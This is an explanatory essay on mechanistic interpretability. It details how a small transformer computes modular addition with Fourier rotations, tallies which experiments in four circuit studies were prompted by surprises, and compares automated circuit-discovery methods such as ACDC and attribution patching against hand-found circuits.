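OpenAI discovered grokking by accident. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, a team member was training a transformer on addition modulo 97, went on holiday and forgot to stop the run. Automatic tests later showed that the network had become accurate on pairs of numbers it had never seen. In an interview with The Inside View, *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda recalls thinking that tiny models trained on clean algorithmic tasks were ideal targets for reverse engineering.

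The network that Nanda and colleagues studied reads three tokens (the numbers $a$ and $b$ and an equals sign) and predicts the sum at the last one. It has one layer with four attention heads and an MLP layer of 512 neurons. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and the team trained the network on 30% of them for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Training included *weight decay*, which constantly shrinks weights unless they help reduce the loss.

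The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%. Before that, its loss on unseen pairs was higher than random guessing would give. Nanda's explanation in the AXRP interview is that a network that has memorised all its training pairs never has to learn to give uncertain answers, so it makes confident mistakes on the rest.

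### Addition as rotation

The algorithm treats each number as a rotation. On a clock face with 113 hours, the number $a$ means turning the hand by $a/113$ of a full circle. Making one turn after the other adds the two numbers. If the total exceeds a full circle, the hand passes its starting point, so the modulus needs no separate step.

The network uses several such clocks, which run at different speeds. On the clock with frequency $k$, each step of one hour turns the hand by the angle $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The calculation has four steps:

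1. The embedding converts $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ for a few frequencies $k$, and does the same for $b$.
2. The attention heads and the MLP layer multiply these values and combine them into the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$. With $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ for the two turns, the trigonometric identities are:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

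$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

3. For each possible answer $c$, the output weights turn the hand back by $c$ hours:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c)$$

4. The network adds these cosines over its frequencies to get the logit of $c$. Every cosine equals 1 when $a+b-c$ is zero or a multiple of 113, so the right answer gets the highest logit.

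The first step is easy because the embedding is a lookup table, so the network only has to store the sine and cosine of 113 values and doesn't learn trigonometry in general. The third step is also easy, because $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are constants that the weights can hold. The second step is difficult because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and most of a transformer's operations only add and rescale.

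A smaller case can be worked by hand. Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, with frequencies 1, 2 and 3. At frequency 1, the number 3 is a turn of 154.3° and 5 is a turn of 257.1°. The first identity gives

$$(-0.901)(-0.223) - (0.434)(-0.975) \approx 0.623$$

which is the cosine of 51.4°, or one seventh of a circle. That is the position of the number 1, as it should be, since 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. Turning back by each possible answer and adding the three frequencies gives the following logits.

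| Answer $c$ | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.5 |

Frequency 1 alone would give the right answer the highest score, but by a margin of only 0.377 (1 against 0.623). With all three frequencies, the margin is 3.5. The wrong answers tie exactly because 1, 2 and 3 are the only distinct frequencies modulo 7 (frequency 4 has the same cosines as frequency 3, and so on).

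Modulo 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, and the network uses five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Because it uses only some of the frequencies, the sums for wrong answers vary, but the principle is the same. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. At frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.990, so its two scores nearly cancel. An answer that is off by 16 scores well at both frequencies but gets a negative score at frequency 52.

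### What the researchers saw first

In the interview with The Inside View, Nanda says that the project began with no particular algorithm in mind, and that Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities came as a surprise. The paper presents the finished algorithm before any of the evidence, so the order of discovery has to come from other sources.

The first clue came before the project, when the OpenAI team plotted the network's internal representations of the numbers in two dimensions and saw them form a circle. Their paper did not say what equation the network was using. A second team had also published a similar plot, based on principal components. In his slides for the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability & Mathematics*, Nanda begins his account of how the work started with these two plots.

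The second clue came from inside the new network. Tom Lieberum, a co-author, built the simplified one-layer version, and the paper's contribution statement credits Lieberum with "finding the surprising periodicity within the model's internals". The network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can plot a head's attention or a neuron's activation for every pair in a grid, with $a$ along one side and $b$ along the other. The grids showed patterns that repeated at regular intervals in both directions.

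These repeating patterns seem to have mattered more than the circle. Nanda has given them as the main reason for trying a Fourier transform. Plotting the two largest principal components of this network's embedding against each other did not produce a circle, because each frequency has its own circle and the two components belonged to different frequencies.

A *discrete Fourier transform* rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. For any function $f$ of a number from 0 to 112, it finds the constants in

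$$f(a) = m + \sum_{k=1}^{56} \big(p_k \cos(w_k a) + q_k \sin(w_k a)\big)$$

Any 113 values, even random ones, can be written as a sum of waves with 113 constants. Being able to write a network's weights this way is therefore not evidence of anything, but finding that most of the constants are close to zero would be. When Nanda transformed the embedding, only six of the 56 frequencies had a noticeable size. The slides compare this result with the same network before training.

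The slides next show that the network's logits for all pairs are close to a weighted sum of just five cosines of the form $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. A slide with the question "Why cos?" follows, and the one after it gives the learned algorithm. If the slides follow the order of discovery, Nanda saw what the network computes before understanding how. The paper presents the same fit much later, as a check on an explanation it has already given. But a talk is also a tidied account, and these slides date from after the paper.

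On AXRP, Nanda recalls that the process took a week and a half of studying the weights, then another week or two of refinement. Nanda mentions being confused for much of that time but says little about what failed. One surprise was that the neurons do some of the multiplication in step 2, even though each neuron only sets negative inputs to zero. Attention had seemed the obvious place for it, because a head multiplies its attention weights by the values it moves.

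Nanda told The Inside View that when they are confused about a system, they plot things and follow up whatever looks odd, without much direction. They credit this habit with most of their biggest insights. The habit fits how the algorithm was found, but Nanda was talking about research in general, and also warned that someone with no hypotheses will find it hard to notice what is surprising.

### The evidence in the paper

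Nanda and colleagues arrange their evidence in four groups. The first, periodicity, covers both the embedding and the logits. A Fourier transform of the logits along both inputs has only 20 sizeable components, all products of waves at the five key frequencies. The embedding also contains a sixth frequency, which plays no significant part later in the network, and the paper does not explain why it is there.

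The second group concerns the weights between the neurons and the logits. Removing the route around the MLP layer left accuracy unchanged, so nothing important seems to bypass that layer. The team could therefore multiply the last two weight matrices into a single map from 512 neurons to 113 logits. The map could have a rank of up to 113, but it is very nearly rank 10, with one cosine and one sine direction for each key frequency. The part of the map outside those ten directions is less than 0.55% of its size.

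The network computes its output from the neuron activations along these directions. According to the algorithm, those activations should be $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$. For each of the ten directions, a single wave of the predicted kind explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. This is the most direct evidence for the trigonometric identities, because the output weights alone don't require the neurons to depend on the sum $a+b$.

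For the third group, the researchers fitted each neuron with a formula that uses only waves of one frequency and products of two such waves. The formula explained over 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons. Neurons with the same frequency form a cluster, and each cluster's output weights contain only that frequency. Nanda explains on AXRP that each neuron in a cluster mixes as many as nine terms, such as $\cos(w_k a)$ or $\sin(w_k a)\cos(w_k b)$, but only two combinations of these terms affect the output.

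Heads 0 and 2 each multiply waves of a single frequency. The attention weights of heads 1 and 3 add up to almost exactly one for every input, so together they just pass on a stronger copy of the embedding. The paper suggests that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that heads 1 and 3 make up for this.

In the last group of experiments, the researchers ablated some waves and kept others. They also replaced parts of the network with the formulas they had fitted.

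| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 433 neurons replaced by their fitted formulas | $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Neurons restricted to waves in $a+b$ at the key frequencies | $0.55 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| All logit components removed except the key frequencies | $0.72 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Logits replaced by the five fitted cosines | $0.47 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Neuron activations restricted to the ten directions | $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
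| The ten directions removed | 5.27 |

Giving all 113 answers the same probability produces a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than a uniform guess. Most of the other changes improve its performance. This result is much stronger than in the study of names, where the isolated circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance. That study left out most of a model that does many other things, while the parts removed from this network were mostly noise.

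These ablations are unusual. In most of them, the researchers ran the network on all pairs, collected the results in one large table, and then removed waves from the table. A wave in $a$ and $b$ exists only across many inputs, so it can't be removed this way from a single run. Nanda concedes on AXRP that this is "a kind of weird thing to do" and that people could reasonably object to it. The explanation also leaves out the 79 neurons that fit no single frequency well, and it describes which products the neurons contain more fully than how they come to contain them.

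### Following the algorithm through training

Once the team knew which waves mattered, it could look for them at earlier points in training. It defined two measures:

- *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when its logits keep only the waves in $a+b$ at the key frequencies, plus a constant. It shows how well the general algorithm would do without interference from memorised answers.
- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are missing from the logits and everything else stays. It shows how much the network still depends on memorised answers: if it has merely memorised, removing a few waves should hardly matter.

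With these measures, training splits into three phases.

| Epochs | Phase | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | falls | stays high | stays high |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| 9,400–14,000 | Clean-up | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The network therefore builds the general algorithm gradually, over thousands of epochs in which its ordinary loss barely changes. Its answers to unseen pairs stay bad during this time because the memorised part adds so much noise, and they improve suddenly when training removes that part.

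Weight decay probably drives the change. Memorising thousands of pairs takes larger weights than the general algorithm does for the same training loss, so weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights, favours the algorithm. The sum of the squared weights falls during circuit formation and then drops sharply during clean-up. Without weight decay or some other form of *regularisation* (any pressure towards simpler solutions), the networks did not grok. The amount of data matters too, since networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised straight away.

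The measures came from the explanation and could not have led to it, because calculating them requires knowing the key frequencies. A partial workaround, given in a footnote in the paper, is to calculate excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and take the highest. That requires knowing that the network works with waves, but not which ones. Neither version predicts when grokking will happen. Nanda accepts this criticism on AXRP and calls it a definite weakness.

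### Which experiments depended on which

The labels are once more an outside reading. The table leaves out the two earlier circle plots, which were other teams' work.

| Experiment | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on training pairs and unseen pairs | Fixed in advance | Defines the behaviour |
| Attention and neuron activations for all pairs | Fixed in advance | Depends on no earlier result |
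| Fourier transform of the embedding | Prompted by a surprise | Activations were unexpectedly periodic |
| Fourier transform of the logits | Aimed by a result | Extends the transform to the output |
| Logits fitted with five cosines | Aimed by a result | Earlier transforms picked the frequencies |
| Fourier transform of the neuron-to-logit map | Aimed by a result | Looks for the same frequencies |
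| Neuron activations along the ten directions | Aimed by a result | The map supplied the directions |
| Each neuron fitted with one frequency | Aimed by a result | Earlier transforms picked the frequencies |
| Output weights of each group of neurons | Aimed by a result | The fits sorted the neurons into groups |
| Attention weights fitted with waves | Aimed by a result | Attention plots had shown the pattern |
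| Fourier transform of what each head writes | Aimed by a result | Looks for the same frequencies |
| Attention formula replaced by a straight line | Aimed by a result | Tests whether heads simply multiply waves |
| Attention from the equals sign to itself removed | Aimed by a result | This attention had turned out to be tiny |
| Knockout of the heads and of the routes around each layer | Fixed in advance | Covers all the main routes |
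| Neurons replaced by fitted formulas | Aimed by a result | Tests the fits |
| Neurons restricted to waves in $a+b$ | Aimed by a result | Tests the proposed algorithm |
| Each frequency removed from the logits | Aimed by a result | Covers all 56, but earlier results led to using waves |
| All but the key frequencies removed | Aimed by a result | Earlier transforms picked the frequencies |
| Ten directions kept or removed | Aimed by a result | The map supplied the directions |
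| Restricted loss over training | Aimed by a result | Needs the key frequencies |
| Excluded loss over training | Aimed by a result | Needs the key frequencies |
| Size of each cosine in the logits over training | Aimed by a result | Needs the key frequencies |
| Number of frequencies in the weights over training | Aimed by a result | The final network used few |
| Sum of squared weights over training | Fixed in advance | Routine record of a training run |
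| Same analysis on other networks | Aimed by a result | Checks whether the algorithm recurs |
| Different amounts of training data | Fixed in advance | Needs no knowledge of the algorithm |
| Different strengths of weight decay | Aimed by a result | Changes in the weights had matched the phases |
| Other forms of regularisation | Aimed by a result | Checks whether weight decay is special |
| Training with lower numerical precision | Aimed by a result | Tests a cause of loss spikes in other runs |
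| Grokking on three other tasks | Aimed by a result | Tests a pattern seen in modular addition |

Only one of the 30 experiments counts as prompted by a surprise, but nearly everything below it in the table depends on it. Counting surprises gives it the same weight as the check on head 0.10 in the study of names, even though that check hardly affected the result.

The label is debatable. "Aimed by a result" would also be reasonable, because a Fourier transform is a standard tool and the periodic grids were an earlier result that suggested using it. But the grids prompted the question of whether the network works with waves at all, rather than just selecting a target for a test that someone already meant to run. The paper's heading for this evidence is "surprising periodicity".

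The count also excludes the surprising discovery of grokking, which came from a training run that the OpenAI team forgot to stop, because that run was part of another study. Without grokking, Nanda might not have studied modular addition.

### Was a Fourier transform an obvious thing to try?

If the transform had been on a fixed list from the start, much of the table would be different. A script could have transformed every weight matrix and every activation, fitted each neuron with each of the 56 frequencies, and removed each frequency from the logits in turn. The network is so small that computing time would not have been an obstacle. So whether a fixed list could have led to the algorithm depends largely on whether its author would have thought to include the transform.

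There is a good case that they would. Numbers modulo 113 form a cycle, and the Fourier transform is the standard way to analyse functions on a cycle. Google's PAIR research group describes modular addition as "naturally periodic" in its introduction to grokking. The circle plots were already public, and the sine and cosine of a steadily growing angle trace out a circle. When Nanda described the algorithm on AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, replied that it made sense once you saw it. Nanda agreed and added that a DeepMind researcher had found the same algorithm independently, so finding it did not depend on one person's insight.

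Nanda nevertheless insists in the same conversation that it was "emphatically not obvious in foresight". Nanda, who has a degree in mathematics and knew that the task was modular addition, still needed a week and a half. The OpenAI team saw the circle but did not publish an algorithm. The mathematics of cycles is also only one of many ideas that someone might have listed. Someone programming this task would probably add the numbers and subtract 113 if the sum was 113 or more, which would suggest looking for ordered numbers and a comparison, as in the study of years. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, a later study, calls the solution such networks find "anything but trivial".

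Nothing in the inputs shows that the numbers form a cycle either. *Short Remark on the (subjective) mathematical ‘naturalness’*, a post about the algorithm, points out that the network receives each number as a *one-hot vector*, a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the number. Before training, 5 is no closer to 6 than to 90. A researcher who runs a Fourier transform has to put the numbers in order first. If someone had renamed the 113 numbers at random, the network would have learned the task equally well, but a transform in the order of the new names would have shown no clear frequencies.

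Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The week and a half covers the whole algorithm, and Nanda doesn't say how long it took to reach the first transform, which may have been the easy part. The independent discovery shows that others could find the algorithm, but it doesn't show how many tried and failed, or whether the DeepMind researcher started from the mathematics or from a trained network.

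The two sides are also partly answering different questions. Nanda had to find the algorithm, whereas someone writing a list only has to include the Fourier transform, which is much easier because they don't need to know what it will show. Someone writing a list specifically for modular addition, with the circle plots at hand, could well have included it, then worked out the trigonometric identities on paper after all the measurements were in. But a researcher who based a list for small transformers in general on the studies of repeated text, names and years would probably have left the transform out, because those studies had no use for it.

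## How many of the experiments were prompted by a surprise, and how reliable is the count?

The four tables list 116 experiments. On this outside reading, a surprise prompted 11 of them.

| Study | Experiments | Fixed in advance | Aimed by a result | Prompted by a surprise | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated text | 21 | 5 (24%) | 12 (57%) | 4 (19%) | 5 |
| Names | 35 | 7 (20%) | 24 (69%) | 4 (11%) | 6 |
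| Years | 30 | 5 (17%) | 23 (77%) | 2 (7%) | 8 |
| Modular addition | 30 | 5 (17%) | 24 (80%) | 1 (3%) | 6 |
| All four | 116 | 22 (19%) | 83 (72%) | 11 (9%) | 8 |

The last column gives the length of the longest chain of experiments in which each needed the result of the one before. In the study of years, the chain starts with the sweep of direct effects and continues with the four sweeps back from MLP 11 to MLP 8. It then goes through the heads' values and the early MLP layers to the test of the longer circuit. The chain for repeated text spans two papers, starting with the composition scores and ending with the smeared-key models. These lengths are rougher than the labels, because whether one experiment needed another is a matter of judgement, and another reader could add or remove a step or two.

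The study of years has the longest chain but only two surprises, both mild. Most of its chain follows a rule that the researchers could have written down at the start. A long chain therefore shows that the experiments, in the form they took, could not all have run at once, but it doesn't show that anyone had to use judgement between them.

### How far the labels can move

Several labels were close calls. A strict reader, who doubts that an experiment really depended on earlier results, would change nine of them:

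- *To fixed in advance:* the curve of in-context learning over training, the ablation of every head for its effect on in-context learning, the six kinds of sentence in the study of names, and both rows that split MLP layers' effects into direct and indirect.
- *To aimed by a result:* the repeated sweep that found the backup heads, the check on head 0.10, the search for missing parts on the number sequence, and the Fourier transform of the embedding.

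Someone who applied the categories more loosely would reclassify five experiments. They would count three as prompted by a surprise: the repeated random tokens, the six kinds of sentence, and the test for a position signal in the duplicate detectors. They would also count the two standard random-token tests in the study of names as "aimed".

| Reading | Fixed in advance | Aimed by a result | Prompted by a surprise |
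|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 27 (23%) | 83 (72%) | 6 (5%) |
| As labelled | 22 (19%) | 83 (72%) | 11 (9%) |
| Loose | 20 (17%) | 82 (71%) | 14 (12%) |

The range for surprises is therefore 5% to 12%, but the true uncertainty is larger because this range covers only the doubts that one reader noticed. A single judgement can also change the classification of many experiments at once. If the Fourier transform belonged on a list written for modular addition, six other experiments that apply it to different parts of the network would belong there too, and 34 experiments (29%) would count as fixed in advance under the strict reading.

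### Which findings depend on the surprises

These shares weight every experiment equally, although some had many others that depended on them. Removing the 11 surprise-prompted experiments and everything that depended on them better shows their importance.

Without the experiments labelled as prompted by a surprise, we would still have the account of how two heads copy repeated text, because none of the experiments in the 2021 paper has that label. The 2022 paper would lose nearly everything. Its team connected the bump in the training curve to in-context learning by checking which tokens' losses had changed, and ten later experiments build on that connection.

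The study of names would still find the three-step algorithm, but its circuit would have 18 heads instead of 26. It would not discover that the model repairs itself, and it would not include the completeness test. With faithfulness as the main test, the 13-head circuit would look like the better result. The knockouts would also still use the old, misleading averages.

Without the surprises, the study of years would lose only three extra components for the number sequence and the evidence that MLP 8 acts mainly through later layers. The study of modular addition would lose the algorithm itself and about 20 of the other 29 experiments.

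Of the 116 experiments, 43 (37%) were prompted by a surprise or depended on one that was. Of these 43, 33 trace back to two experiments, the comparison of tokens' losses over the bump and the Fourier transform of the embedding. The count rises to about 47 on the loose reading and falls to about 10 on the strict reading, mostly because the Fourier transform no longer counts as a surprise. Whether surprises look marginal or central therefore depends largely on how the Fourier transform is labeled, and either label is reasonable.

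The deletions show only what these teams would have missed. Someone else might have reached the same findings by another route, just as the DeepMind researcher independently came up with the modular-addition algorithm.

### What papers leave out

In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), Nanda, who has supervised more than 20 papers, divides research into four stages: choosing a problem (*ideation*), gathering information without a clear hypothesis (*exploration*), testing specific hypotheses (*understanding*), and turning the findings into claims and evidence that will convince others (*distillation*). Nanda writes that researchers often start without knowing the right questions, and that finding them is often most of the work of exploration. Researchers can also return to exploration after getting odd results during understanding.

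Papers mostly report the last two stages, when the researchers already have a hypothesis and most of their experiments have a target. Experiments with a target count as "aimed by a result", so the 72% in the table may reflect what gets published more than how the teams spent their time.

Nanda, an author of the 2022 paper on in-context learning, told the AXRP podcast that researchers usually gather messy evidence first and design polished experiments once they are fairly convinced. Each line of evidence in that paper was its own polished investigation, and serious bugs forced the team to rerun experiments several times. The table for that study omits the failed runs.

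Writing a paper can also change what a project appears to have been about. Nanda's first write-up of the modular-addition work, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), presents the link between grokking and sudden changes during training as its most important claim. In the later paper, Nanda and colleagues lead with measures of hidden progress and put some of the earlier speculation in an appendix. Nanda advises authors to build a paper around one to three specific claims that share a theme, which leaves little room for experiments that led elsewhere.

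These habits hide dependence on earlier results. At least two of the 11 surprises are known only from material outside the papers' main text. A contribution statement records how the bump led to the work on in-context learning, and an informal account of the study of names shows that the three-name averages replaced ones that had failed. Without these two sources, the count would be nine. The low count for the study of years may partly reflect its much thinner informal record.

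There is also a bias toward overcounting, because a surprise makes a good story and authors have a reason to mention one and perhaps to exaggerate how unexpected it was. *My Research Process* (2025), also by Nanda, warns researchers against choosing a narrative because it looks good. Clear cases of this are hard to find in the four studies. The backup heads come closest, since the team already made a habit of checking for missed copies. The omissions are better documented than the exaggerations, so the count of 11 is more likely too low than too high.

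### Twenty hours on Othello

Another of Nanda's projects, from around the time of these studies, is much better documented. Other researchers had trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the moves so far. They found that the model kept track of the board, but they needed a complicated classifier to read it from the model's internal values. A *linear probe*, which looks for a single direction in those values, did not work. As Nanda explained to The Inside View, linear probes do work if they look for "the current player's colour" and "the other colour" instead of black and white.

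Nanda got the main results in about 20 hours over two and a half days, and later turned the research notes into a narrative. Nanda first considered taking apart one of the complicated classifiers, but that seemed too laborious. Looking at attention patterns instead yielded little progress, so Nanda turned to activation patching. Nanda planned to compare two games with similar boards, but these were hard to construct, so Nanda changed the last move of one game instead. Patching whole layers was not specific enough, so Nanda turned to single neurons.

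Patching a single neuron then restored a striking 75% of the effect of the changed move. Nanda dropped everything else to study that neuron and found that it responded to a particular pattern of the two players' pieces, whichever player was black. This suggested the new kind of probe, which Nanda tried immediately, without checking more neurons first.

By an outside count, the plan changed about seven times before the probe. Nearly all the work up to that point was exploration, although the notes do not break down the hours by stage. For modular addition, Nanda estimated that finding the algorithm took a week and a half and refining it took another week or two, which would make exploration 43–60% of that time. The estimate excludes the writing and much of the later work on training. No comparable figures exist for the studies of names and years.

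The successful probe followed from an unexpected result with one neuron. If a short paper had reported only the probe, an outside reader would probably have labelled it "fixed in advance", because anyone could have trained a linear probe for the current player's pieces without seeing any earlier result. Some of the most important experiments in the four tables could be mislabelled in the same way.

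The notes have gaps too. Nanda does not remember exactly where the idea of relabelling the pieces by player came from, although it was the most important step. An earlier clue was that some attention heads attended only to one player's moves, but Nanda recognised it only in hindsight. Even a careful account written soon afterwards may not show whether a surprise, a hypothesis or a slow build-up of hints prompted an experiment.

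Other records come closer to a log. Wong (2025) describes a later project on a smaller version of Othello, whose main work took 16 hours over two days, and includes early ideas and follow-ups that improved the results. Nanda went further in *Real-Time Research Recording* (2022) by filming a test of whether a transformer without position information could learn to predict the previous token, and found that a two-layer model could. The recording includes 15 minutes of debugging, which a paper would almost certainly have left out.

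Most of this evidence comes from one researcher, Nanda, who helped with two of the four studies and prefers to explore. He writes in *My Research Process* that research needs rounds of feedback "that can't be parallelised", because people start a project confused and need one result to choose the next experiment. If so, a list fixed in advance would be a poor substitute for choosing experiments along the way. But he is judging from experience and gives no comparison with a team that worked from a fixed list.

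### Four successes

The four studies are famous because they worked, so they can show that a surprise sometimes led to an important finding, but not how often following a surprise leads to one. Suppose 100 teams each spend a month on an unexpected result and 96 find nothing. If the other four publish well-known papers, a count based on those papers would be the same as if all 100 teams had succeeded.

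Failures appear to be common. Nanda told AXRP that several projects they had mentored reached an elegant hypothesis that turned out to be wrong or to miss a simpler explanation. *My Research Process* warns that a failed direction can take weeks or months. It also estimates, from impression rather than measurement, that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors were not sceptical enough. Nanda considers the Othello project lucky. Greenblatt's mostly unpublished work on how models choose between "is" and "was" received far less attention than the study of names, although both came from the same organisation.

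The choice of problems adds to the selection effect. In a later review of the modular-addition work, Nanda says that grokking was a "semi-accidentally" good choice, because people already cared about it and the network was unusually easy to understand. The study of names also deliberately started from a clearly defined task. Easier problems may produce fewer surprises, in which case 9% would be too low for circuit analysis in general. They may also make the cause of a surprise easier to find, which would make following up on surprises look more worthwhile than it usually is.

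Failures of fixed lists also go unreported, because a researcher who runs 50 standard measurements and learns nothing has little to publish. To compare the two approaches, we would need to know how often each succeeds on similar problems and how much effort it takes, and these four studies report neither.

### What a better count would need

A good log would record each experiment when someone starts it, including those that fail or turn out to have a bug, along with a prediction written before the result. Without a prediction, people have to judge surprise from memory, and they may not count a result that later seems obvious. *My Research Process* already recommends tracking time with software and writing down goals, so keeping such a log would take only a little more work. Experiments run by AI agents produce much of this record automatically.

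Several people should then label the experiments without seeing one another's choices. Raw agreement between them would be misleading, because one label is so common. Two people who assigned labels at random, with the shares found here, would still agree about 56% of the time:

$$0.19^2 + 0.72^2 + 0.09^2 \approx 0.56$$

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance, then

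$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two labellers who agreed on 80% of these experiments would have a kappa of only about 0.55. The labels used here came from a single reading, so they have no agreement rate at all.

The sample should include all the projects that researchers start, whether or not they succeed. A training programme such as REMIX, where Hanna and Liu began the study of years, would suit this because many people start similar projects at the same time and few become well known. If each team recorded its predictions and kept a log until its project ended, researchers could count how many surprises led to a finding, how many came from bugs, and how many were investigated for weeks without explaining anything.

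## Could an exhaustive sweep have located the same components?

Locating a circuit is the more mechanical half of a circuit analysis, and several programs now do it. These programs are the best available test of whether researchers had to choose their sweeps one at a time. Most of the evidence comes from the studies of names and years, because the programs' developers checked their results against those two circuits. The modular-addition network adds little evidence because it had almost nothing to locate.

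### Deleting connections one by one

ACDC, the scripted sequence described earlier, works backward from the output. It replaces each connection's value with the value from a contrasting prompt and deletes the connection if the predictions change little. GPT-2 small has 32,923 connections if each head's queries, keys and values count as separate inputs.

To state the rule exactly, let $G$ be the full model, $H$ the circuit as it stands, and $H'$ the same circuit without the connection being tested. ACDC deletes the connection if

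$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H') - D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

Here $D_{KL}$, the *KL divergence*, measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are identical. The user sets the threshold $\tau$. Each deletion can add almost $\tau$ to the divergence, so the finished circuit's divergence from the model may be much larger than $\tau$.

For the study of years, Conmy and colleagues report a run that kept 68 connections. All 68 belong to the hand-found circuit, and they cover all five of its component types. The version of that circuit used for the comparison has 262 connections, so the run recovered only about a quarter of them.

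The names task was harder. The run that Conmy and colleagues highlight kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found, and these nine are enough to do the task. The run took eight minutes on one A100 graphics processor. The nine include name movers and S-inhibition heads, but the paper is inconsistent about whether they include previous-token heads. The run missed the negative heads, and the paper lists no backup heads among those it found.

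Lowering the threshold from 0.0575 to 0.00398 did include both negative heads. The circuit then had 443 connections and included several heads that are not in the hand-found circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. When Conmy and colleagues had ACDC maximise the logit difference instead of minimising the KL divergence, it found no negative heads at any threshold. This is because deleting a head that lowers the logit for "Mary" raises the logit difference, so the deletion counts as an improvement.

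ACDC misses the backup heads for a different reason. Cutting off the name movers does too much damage, so ACDC keeps them, and the backup heads contribute little while the name movers are in place. ACDC therefore never tests the backup heads with the name movers cut off, which is when they would matter.

ACDC also found two induction heads and a previous-token head when run on repeated text in a two-layer attention-only model. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had identified the same three heads. ACDC's performance depended on the order in which it visited the heads.

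These are individual runs at chosen thresholds. Conmy and colleagues also evaluated the method over a range of thresholds, scoring how well it separates the connections in the hand-found circuit from all the others. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Replacement value and measure | Names | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting prompts, KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.853 |
| Contrasting prompts, the task's own measure | 0.589 | 0.461 |
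| Zeros, KL divergence | 0.539 | 0.701 |
| Zeros, the task's own measure | 0.447 | 0.491 |

The featured run on the years task used the task's own measure, probability difference, which scores below chance over the whole range. Part of the reason is that the scoring deliberately uses pessimistic assumptions about the gaps between runs. Researchers can identify the good run by comparing the results with a known circuit, but nobody had one in 2022.

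An older method, which ranks components by gradients and was published in 2019 for pruning unneeded heads, did surprisingly well in the same comparison. Adapted to use contrasting prompts, it scored 0.836 on the name-picking task, not far behind ACDC. When Conmy and colleagues scored whole components instead of connections, its best score was only 0.728, against 0.880 for ACDC. Still, something close to a usable set of tests chosen in advance for locating the circuit existed before the name-picking study began.

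### Scoring every connection at once

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used the gradient idea to sweep over connections, a method called *edge attribution patching*. Exact activation patching needs a new run of the model for every connection. Their method estimates all the results from two ordinary runs, one on each prompt, and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to get gradients.

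If a connection carries $e_{\text{clean}}$ on the original prompt and $e_{\text{corr}}$ on the contrasting one, the estimated effect of patching it on a measure $L$ is

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

The gradient gives the effect of a very small change, and the formula assumes that the effect grows at that rate all the way to $e_{\text{corr}}$. One backward pass is enough because components add their outputs to the residual stream, so all the connections into a given input share one gradient.

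The user then sorts the connections by the size of their scores and keeps as many as they want. Each score comes from the unmodified model and doesn't depend on the others, so the full set of measurements can be fixed in advance, unlike in ACDC.

The upfront battery did better than the scripted sequence on two of three tasks (names, years, and completing the documentation of Python functions), while ACDC with the KL divergence did best on the third. Syed and colleagues found this surprising because the estimates are poor. On the Python task, they explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects. The worst errors involved connections directly from the embeddings, where the true effect levels off as the change grows but the estimate keeps rising.

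The method also fails completely when $L$ is the KL divergence from the undamaged model, the measure that worked best for ACDC. That divergence is zero at the start and can't be negative, so the starting point is a minimum and every gradient there is zero.

A good ranking requires less accuracy than good estimates, which probably explains the result. For the names, only six connections outside the hand-found circuit scored above 0.25 or below −0.25. The battery also picks up the negative heads, because it sorts scores by size and ignores their sign. Connections from the name movers mostly have negative scores, while those from the negative heads mostly have positive scores, as their opposite effects would suggest. For heads earlier in the circuit, the scores centre on zero, and their signs don't indicate the direction of a head's effect.

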